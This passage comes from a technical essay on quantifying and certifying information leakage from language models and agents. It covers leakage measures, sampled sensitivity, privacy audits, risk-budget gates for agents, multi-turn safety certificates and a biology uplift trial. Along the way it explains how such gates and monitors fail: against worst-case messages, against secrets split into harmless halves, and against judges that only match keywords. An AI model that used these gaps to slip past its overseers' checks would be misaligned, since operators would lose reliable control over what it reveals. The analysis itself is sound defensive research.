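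*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) notes that researchers know much less about how risks add up under measures that compare a reader's beliefs before and after a release than they do under differential privacy. Without a rule for adding up these risks, a statistical agency may have to cancel a planned release because it interacts with an earlier one, even though both looked safe alone. A model operator with millions of conversations would face the same problem with every reply.

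### Measuring the chance of a correct guess

Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring the danger directly, by how likely the reader is to guess the secret in one try. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the chance of a correct guess, averaged over outputs. By this measure, the dangerous program, which sometimes prints the whole number, leaks about 61 bits, and the program that prints nine binary digits leaks 9.

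Smith didn't think one number could describe every threat. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of a number also leaks 61 bits. Its reader never knows the whole number but always has it down to eight possibilities. If the reader can try several guesses, this program is worse than the one that prints everything one time in eight. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program that sometimes prints everything may be worse, because its reader knows when a guess is certain to be right.

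Several replies together can also have more min-entropy leakage than the sum of their separate leakages. Suppose a reader thinks option C is 90 per cent likely and option B 10 per cent, and each reply independently names the right one of the two with probability 6/7. After one reply that names B, the reader still thinks C is 60 per cent likely. One reply never changes the best guess, so it leaks zero. Two replies that both name B make B 80 per cent likely. With two replies, the reader's overall chance of guessing right rises from 90 to 95.5 per cent, so the pair leaks something even without any masked code.

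Maximal leakage avoids this by covering every question about the secret that a reader might want to answer, instead of only the secret itself. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret, expressed as a logarithm. It has a simple formula:

L = log Σ_y max_x P(y|x),

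where P(y|x) is the probability of output y when the secret is x. For the reader torn between B and C, each reply now leaks ln(12/7), or 0.54 nats. The formula doesn't depend on how likely the reader thinks each secret is, provided that none is impossible. Issa and colleagues show that the result stays the same if the reader gets several guesses or chooses what to guess after seeing the output.

But the sum still averages over outputs, and Issa and colleagues assume a designer who tolerates a revealing event if it is rare enough. For the silent model, the formula gives ln(0.99 + 4 × 0.01), or about 0.03 nats.

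Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, remove this last average by giving every output its own score:

ℓ(y) = log max_x P(x|y)/P(x).

This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which output y raises the reader's belief in any possible secret. Like maximal leakage, it applies whatever the reader is trying to learn. The table compares the measures in bits for a reader who initially considers every secret equally likely, in which case min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are equal.

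| Mechanism | Mutual information | Maximal leakage | Most revealing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit number, all of it one time in eight | 8.2 | 61 | 64 |
| 64-bit number, always the last nine digits | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Four options, true reply 1% of the time | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Four options, always a reply, right 32.4% of the time | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Maximal leakage corrects the ranking of Smith's programs, but it makes the silent model look about nine times safer than the one that always answers. Only the last column shows that the silent model can reveal everything. With a score ℓ(y) for each output y, an operator can require every output to stay under a cap, or allow outputs to exceed it with probability at most δ. Limiting only the average of e^ℓ(y) is equivalent to limiting maximal leakage.

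In the version with δ, processing an output can break the guarantee. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) gives an example of a mechanism whose outputs leak at most ln(10/9) except with probability 0.1. After a later step merges its four outputs into two, both leak ln(6/5), which is over the cap. A yes-or-no secret can produce these figures. Suppose nine replies in ten make one answer 56 per cent likely and the rest make one answer certain. If the operator's software rewrites the replies so that the weak hints and the certain answers look alike, every reply makes one answer 60 per cent likely. Nobody learns the secret for certain any more, but every reply now exceeds the cap, where only one in ten did before. Saeidian and colleagues propose a stricter version that covers any later processing of the output.

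### What these measures would need for free text

All three repaired measures need a list of possible secrets. For instructions, nobody can write one down, as with the comparison between two worlds.

To compute min-entropy leakage, the operator also needs the probability the reader gives each entry on the list, and must recompute the leakage for every combination of replies because the scores for single replies can't be added together. Geoffrey Smith gives an example with a secret password. Testing whether the password equals a given number leaks 1 bit, and so does testing whether it is at least that number. After 64 tests of the first kind, a 64-bit password is still practically safe, but 64 well-chosen tests of the second kind reveal it completely.

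Maximal leakage doesn't need the reader's probabilities, but calculating it requires a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹² replies of 100 tokens. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and is larger still if some secrets are very unlikely. An operator could estimate it for a model that answers only yes or no, but not for one that writes paragraphs.

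Pointwise maximal leakage is the most practical of the three, since the operator can calculate it for one proposed reply. The operator also doesn't need a list of hazardous texts or a test of whether two texts mean the same thing, because the score depends only on how much likelier the reply is under one secret than on average. If the secret is in a letter that the model reads, the operator can run the model once for each possible version of the letter, which takes four runs for a four-option question and a million for the code. If the model learned the secret in training, the operator would need a separate model for each possible answer and would have to decide what else differs between them.

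If the model withholds only the replies that score too high, withholding a reply can itself reveal the secret, as the query auditors' refusals did. The operator therefore has to give a withheld reply its own score.

The operator must also specify how likely the reader thought each secret was. Saeidian and colleagues suggest that operators can often find or estimate these probabilities, for instance from population maps when the secret is a location. That works for a person picked at random, but not for a reader who already knows five digits of the code. Issa and colleagues show that if the operator takes the worst case over all readers' probabilities as well, the cap becomes local differential privacy. This is the same cap that applied to the survey respondent's coin flip, and it limits the ratio of an answer's probabilities under any two secrets. The silent model has no finite ε under this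 cap because it never names option B unless B is right.

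## What is lost when leakage is measured instead of proved

An operator who can't derive a cap on leakage from free-text answers can still run the model, measure the leakage and use the measurement as the cap. Statisticians have tried the same with sensitivity, because the worst case over all possible datasets may be too hard to work out or far worse than anything in the data they hold.

### Sensitivity of the data one holds

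Suppose an employer wants to publish the median salary, with salaries capped at 200,000 euros. The sensitivity of the median is the full 200,000 euros, because in a firm where half the staff earn nothing and the other half earn the cap, changing one salary can move the median from one end to the other. Real payrolls don't look like that. Several people near the middle earn almost the same, so one changed salary moves the median by a few euros. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a paper from 2007, call this smaller figure the local sensitivity:

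LS(D) = max |f(D) − f(D′)|,

where the maximum runs only over the neighbours D′ of the dataset D that the employer actually holds.

Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity would make a published median much more accurate, but the amount of noise can then reveal the data. Suppose seven employees each received a bonus of either nothing or 10,000 euros, and the company publishes the median. If five received nothing, the median is 0 and stays 0 whichever single bonus changes. The local sensitivity is 0, so the company adds no noise and publishes exactly 0. If only four received nothing, the median is still 0, but changing one bonus could move it to 10,000, so the company adds noise and publishes some other number. Someone who knows that six of the bonuses are four zeros and two of 10,000 can work out the seventh from whether the published figure is exactly 0. This mechanism isn't differentially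 private for any finite ε, and allowing a small δ doesn't help, because the revealing output is practically certain.

Nissim and colleagues fix this by limiting how much the noise level can change between neighbouring datasets. The smooth sensitivity of D is the largest value of LS(D′)·e^(−β·d) over all datasets D′, where d is the number of records in which D′ differs from D and β is a small constant. The two bonus datasets differ in one record, so their noise levels now differ by a factor of at most e^β, and the company adds a lot of noise to both. The method works better on larger, more typical datasets. For 10,000 salaries spread evenly between 0 and 200,000 euros and ε = 0.1, the noise on the median is about 2,000 euros, up to a constant factor, instead of 2 million.

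An operator who measures how revealing each reply is, and blurs only the revealing ones, repeats the mistake with the bonuses, because a vague reply is a clue, just as a refusal is. To vary the blurring smoothly, the operator would have to know how revealing the reply would be for every other possible dataset, including very different ones. Nissim and colleagues note that even for ordinary tables, the smooth sensitivity of some functions is NP-hard to compute, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

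### Sensitivity estimated by sampling

When a query is a complicated computer program, nobody may be able to derive its sensitivity at all. Rubinstein and Aldà (2017), in *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, estimate it by experiment. The statistician

1. chooses a probability distribution P that resembles the data,
2. draws a dataset from P, plus one spare record,
3. runs the program, swaps the spare record for one in the dataset, runs the program again and notes how much the output changed, and
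4. repeats this m times, sorts the changes and uses one of the largest as the sensitivity.

The procedure works for any program, and the noise can be much smaller than a proved bound would require. For a program that learned to sort points into two classes, the sampled sensitivity was about 0.01, while the bound that Rubinstein and Aldà could prove was above 20. The procedure also handles averages of values with no upper limit, which have no finite sensitivity, as long as very large values are rare.

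Measuring sensitivity instead of proving a bound on it weakens the guarantee. Under random differential privacy, the usual inequality holds with probability at least 1 − γ over pairs of neighbouring datasets drawn from a distribution P. For γ = 5 per cent, the theorem requires about 1,300 samples and takes the largest observed change as the sensitivity.

The rare pairs outside the guarantee may be the ones that matter. On the payroll with one very highly paid employee in 10,000, a random swap changes the total about twice in 10,000 draws, so there is a 77 per cent chance that 1,300 samples include no such swap. The sampled sensitivity is then 0, the employer adds no noise, and anyone who knows the other salaries can calculate the highest one to the euro. The guarantee still holds, because it allows failure on 5 per cent of pairs and this failure affects only 0.02 per cent.

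A smaller γ requires many more samples. When γ is one in a million, the theorem requires about nine trillion. A simpler argument requires only about a million if the statistician uses the largest sampled change as the sensitivity estimate, because a new change drawn the same way exceeds all of a million earlier ones with probability at most one in a million and one.

Drawing more samples does not protect against choosing the wrong P. Rubinstein and Aldà prove that if the real records come from a slightly different distribution, γ rises by at most √((n+1)τ/2), where n is the number of records and τ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. With 1,000 records, a divergence of 0.002 nats per record allows γ to reach 1, so the guarantee no longer limits leakage.

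### Ten thousand queries without a leak

To test a language model in the same way, an operator can draw queries from some source, such as logs of past conversations, and count the replies that leak. Suppose 10,000 queries produce no leak. If the leak rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)^10,000, which falls below 5 per cent once r exceeds 3 in 10,000. The operator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For any large number of queries without a leak, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by that number. For the 48 attempts in which ADLER revealed no planted code, it is about 6 per cent.

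A service that answers a million queries a day could pass a test of 10,000 queries and still leak 300 times a day. To show that the leak rate is below one in a billion, the operator would need three billion queries without a leak.

These limits apply only to future queries that come from the same source as the sampled ones. Suppose a chatbot gives the code to a safe to anyone who quotes the owner's six-digit customer number, and each test query contains a random six-digit number. There is a 99 per cent chance that all 10,000 test queries miss the right number. The measured limit is correct, because a random query leaks the code only one time in a million, but anyone who knows the customer number gets the code at once. A differential privacy cap would cover that person's query too, because it holds for every query.

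The count also depends on what the operator recognises as a leak. If a program checks each reply separately, it will flag neither the reply that gives the year the town hall opened nor the reply that explains how the owner made the code from that year. If a language model does the checking, a better reader may still find a secret that it missed, as Opus 4.6 did in the stories by DeepSeek V3.2.

### Bits leaked per query

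Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to convert a measured leakage into a number of questions. T is what the questioner wants to find out, Z is everything visible in one reply, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. According to their law, the questioner needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

questions, where ε, in this formula only, is the chance of error that the questioner tolerates. An operator who knew I could use the law to decide how many questions to allow each person.

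A one-bit secret is enough to contradict the formula. Suppose the safe is equally likely to be upstairs or downstairs, and the model truthfully says which. One reply leaks one bit and leaves the questioner certain. But under the formula, the questioner needs at least 6.6 questions for a 1 per cent chance of error and at least 19.9 for one in a million. An operator who relied on the formula to allow six questions would reveal the secret in the first reply.

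The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result. The replies must supply at least as much information as the questioner's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that the tolerated error leaves. For one bit and a 1 per cent error, this is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, so one question can suffice. Kaneko and Baldwin show that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε) and then conclude that the replies must supply at least log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow.

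For larger secrets, the law has another derivation, which works if (1 − ε)·log₂K − 1 is at least log₂(1/ε), where K is the number of possible secrets and ε is the error rate. A six-digit code meets this condition at a 1 per cent error rate, but the law is then much weaker than Fano's inequality. At one bit per reply, the law gives a minimum of 7 questions, while Fano's inequality gives 19. With two possible secrets, the condition fails because the left side is negative.

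Follow-up questions cause a separate problem, as they did with the thousand drawers. Suppose the questioner wants both the number of the right drawer and the code in it. A first question leaks at most about 10 bits on average, so two questions should leak at most 20. But asking which drawer is right and then naming it in the second question yields about 30. Kaneko and Baldwin state their theorem for questions that depend on earlier replies, but they calculate I from what the questioner believed at the start. Even Fano's inequality, used with that I, would give a minimum of three questions here, when two are enough.

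### Estimates that err on the wrong side

The operator also needs a value for I, the mutual information between reply and target. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate it with three methods. Each trains a neural network to tell real pairs of reply and target from mismatched ones and is meant to give a lower bound on I. They take the largest of the three results as a "conservative estimate".

If the operator's estimate of I is too low, the formula allows too many questions, because I is in the denominator. If the estimate is 0.1 bits and the true figure is 1 bit, the formula gives ten times as many safe questions as it should. A network that can't detect a masked code in a reply would estimate nearly zero bits, and the formula would allow an almost unlimited number of questions. The operator needs an upper bound on I, and increasing a lower bound doesn't guarantee one.

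There is also a limit on how much information any method can certify from a sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from N samples can't exceed the order of ln N if it assumes nothing about the distribution. Suppose a model always states a secret code. A thousand randomly chosen six-digit codes contain no repeats 61 per cent of the time, and a thousand sixty-digit codes practically never contain any. A sample without repeats therefore can't show whether each reply leaks 13.8 nats, as with six digits, or 138, as with sixty.

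Even a large sample is not enough to establish an upper bound on average leakage. A reply that occurs less than once in N times may well be missing from a sample of N replies, and it may reveal the whole secret. If the secret is a six-digit code, such a reply can add only a limited amount to the average, but if the secret is a set of instructions, it could add any amount.

### Why a privacy audit gives only a lower bound

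Privacy researchers use experiments to check the ε of a trained model, but these audits can only show that ε is at least some value. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained many models with and without specially chosen data and tested how well they could tell the two groups apart. Under ε-differential privacy, a test for whether a record was in the training data can come out positive at most e^ε times as often when the record was there as when it wasn't. If the test is positive for 60 per cent of the models trained with the record and 20 per cent of the others, ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, before allowing for chance.

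Training many models takes a lot of compute, so Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, test many records in a single run. They flip a coin for each record to decide whether to include it, train the model and then guess the coin flips. If training satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, they can do no better than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

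Suppose an auditor gets 75 of 100 guesses right. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance of a correct guess is then at least 0.67, so ε is at least 0.7. The true value might be ln 3, as it is for the survey respondent with her coin, or it might be much higher if the auditor guessed poorly. An auditor who guessed at random would get about 50 right and could conclude only that ε is at least 0.

Even when every guess is correct, a test can prove only a small amount of leakage. The table gives the most leakage that N trials can establish in each kind of test, at 95 per cent confidence.

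| Trials, N | Highest leak rate still possible after N queries without a leak | Highest lower bound on ε from N correct guesses out of N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 12.7 |

A mechanism that publishes every record has no finite ε, but an audit of 100 records can show only that ε is at least 3.5. Auditing ten times as many records raises this lower bound by 2.3, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of records audited, much like McAllester's limit.

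Many proposed privacy defences are supported by measurements rather than proofs. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five of these. The earlier evaluations had used weak tests and had not shown how much the most vulnerable records leaked. Stronger tests aimed at those records found about ten times as much leakage as the earlier evaluations had suggested.

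### A risk budget for agents

Some recent methods use measurements to quantify leakage over a whole sequence of steps, which is closer to what a hazard budget has to do. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. An agent might read a private certificate, copy a field into a note and later email the note to an outsider. These steps leak the field only in combination, as with the two harmless halves of a secret.

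Their gate gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops the agent before the first action whose score exceeds a threshold. A ledger records whether any event from a fixed list of harms happened before the stop. To set the threshold, the operator replays n past episodes and picks the highest one for which

(1 + number of harmful episodes) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the tolerated rate of harm. Yu and colleagues used 492 episodes for this. At α = 5 per cent, the threshold may therefore let through at most 23 harmful ones. They prove that the expected rate of harm in a new episode is then at most α, whatever the actions within an episode have to do with one another.

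Counting harm over the whole episode improves on counting it per action. An agent that takes 20 actions per episode and leaks data in one of them has a harmful-action rate of 5 per cent, so it could satisfy a 5 per cent limit while leaking in every episode. At three of the four settings compared in the experiments, a gate calibrated on harmful actions let through as much harm as no gate at all, with harm occurring in 13 to 23 per cent of episodes. The gates calibrated on whole episodes stayed within their limits on average.

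Yu and colleagues call α a risk budget, but each new episode gets the same α, however many came before. The guarantee therefore allows someone who runs 20 episodes at 5 per cent to cause one harmful episode on average, and the method keeps no running total that would limit them. With n logged episodes, the method also can't certify an α below 1/(n + 1). A limit of one in a million would need about a million logged episodes, and the same problem arises when sensitivity is estimated from the largest sampled change.

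The proof assumes that past and new episodes are exchangeable, meaning that any order is equally likely. This fails if people change what they ask once they learn what the gate lets through, or if an operator applies a threshold set on ordinary customers to someone who is looking for the secret. The bound also covers only harm that the ledger records. The ledger's rules detect events such as a marked piece of private text in an outgoing message, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss a paraphrase and that nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors. Writing such a ledger for hazard leakage would require solving the problem of recognising hazardous text.

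One of their results applies directly to questioners with different prior knowledge. If a gate receives the same input in a harmful case and a harmless one, it has to treat both the same way. Suppose one in five people who ask when the town hall opened needs the year to complete the code, and the gate can't tell which ones do. To keep the expected rate of harm among everyone who asks at 5 per cent, the gate can answer only one in four of them, so it turns away three out of four pupils with an essay to write.

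### A certificate for long conversations

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) start by multiplying per-turn safety probabilities in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least 0.95, regardless of the earlier turns and what the user writes, its probability of staying safe throughout a conversation is at least about 0.60 for 10 turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50.

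Taking logarithms turns the product of the per-turn safety probabilities into a sum, which can be tracked like a differential privacy budget. A turn that is safe with probability 0.95 uses ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051. A conversation that has to stay safe with probability 0.9 has a budget of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, which is enough for two turns.

Liu and colleagues sort conversations into groups by their embeddings and estimate separately how safe the model is within a group and when a conversation moves between groups. They also estimate β, the chance that a turn leaves the conversation safe and not much closer to being unsafe. For GPT-4o, this raised the certified probability that a conversation stays safe from 0.44 to 0.55 for five turns and from 0.20 to 0.32 for ten. For the smaller LLaMA-2, the certified probability was 0.02 at 20 turns. In their tests, conversations stayed safe more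 often than certified, which is consistent with the certificate but can't confirm it for untested conversations.

The rule for combining the turns is proved, but the numbers that go into it are measured. By definition, β has to hold for every permitted strategy the other person might use. Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 sampled combinations of conversation and message per group, and take the lower end of a confidence interval. That interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a person who deliberately chooses the worst message. If 99 of every 100 possible messages are harmless and the remaining one always produces an unsafe reply, the sampled rate of safe replies will be about 99 per cent, but the rate for someone who picks that message is zero.

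Sampling error also matters more as conversations get longer. If all 100 sampled turns are safe, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that a randomly drawn turn is safe at least 97 per cent of the time. Over 20 turns, the lower bound on the chance that all of them are safe falls to 55 per cent. Raising that bound to 99 per cent would take about 6,000 sampled turns without a failure, even if no user were trying to cause a leak.

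In the main experiments, the other person may also change at most five characters of a reference message, so the certificate doesn't cover a message with a different meaning. Liu and colleagues formed the groups from 500 safe conversations, which may not resemble unsafe ones. By default, they use a list of keywords and refusal phrases to judge whether a reply is safe, so a conversation that reveals a code in two harmless halves would count as safe throughout.

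### A trial with 153 novices

Operators can also measure what people manage to do with a model's help, without scoring any replies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

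The trial also estimated that the group with models did better on a typical single task, by a factor of about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models making success a quarter less likely to models making it more than twice as likely, including no effect. Only nine people finished the whole set, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference in completion.

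The trial measures harm more directly than any bound in nats, because it tests what people can do afterwards. No information measure can show whether someone who has read the right steps can carry them out. But the result is an average over people with little experience who each read many replies, so it can't show how much any one reply contributed. If one reply gave one participant a missing piece, the completion rate would change by little more than one percentage point, well within chance variation.

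The trial also gives little evidence about the most capable users. Suppose models help only one person in 200, someone who already knows everything except one last fact. A random group of 77 people would include nobody like that 68 per cent of the time, and a trial that recruits novices deliberately excludes them. The result also applies only to the mid-2025 models the participants used. A later model would need another trial, whereas a cap built into the way a mechanism draws its replies still holds if the operator changes the model, provided the proof doesn't depend on the old one.

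### What measurement does well

Measurements are most useful for comparing safeguards, because many of the errors affect both results when an operator tests two safeguards on the same queries with the same reader. In the tests of ADLER with planted codes, a budget of 16 nats made a large difference, although the proof guaranteed nothing at that budget. The ranking can still change with a better reader, which is why Aerni and colleagues adapted their tests to each defence.

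A measurement can also show that a safeguard has failed. One reply that contains the code refutes any claim that the model never states it, even if 10,000 other replies were harmless. If a system has a claimed ε of 1 and an audit shows that ε is almost certainly at least 3, then the proof or the program is wrong. An experiment confirmed the flaw in ADePT's proof this way. An auditor needs only a lower bound on ε to detect such a failure.

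Operators can also use measurements to set limits that they expect to revise. In the scheme of Yu and colleagues, an operator with 492 logged episodes and a 5 per cent limit can repeat the calibration every month. If the current threshold lets through 40 harmful episodes in the new log, the operator lowers it until no more than 23 remain. The new threshold reflects how people now use the system, until their use changes again. But the operator learns about the 40 episodes only after they have happened, so recalibration works best for harms that are tolerable once and preventable the next time, such as the leak of a safe's code, which the owner can change. It works less well when an answer reveals a dangerous method, because nobody can withdraw the method from people who have read it.
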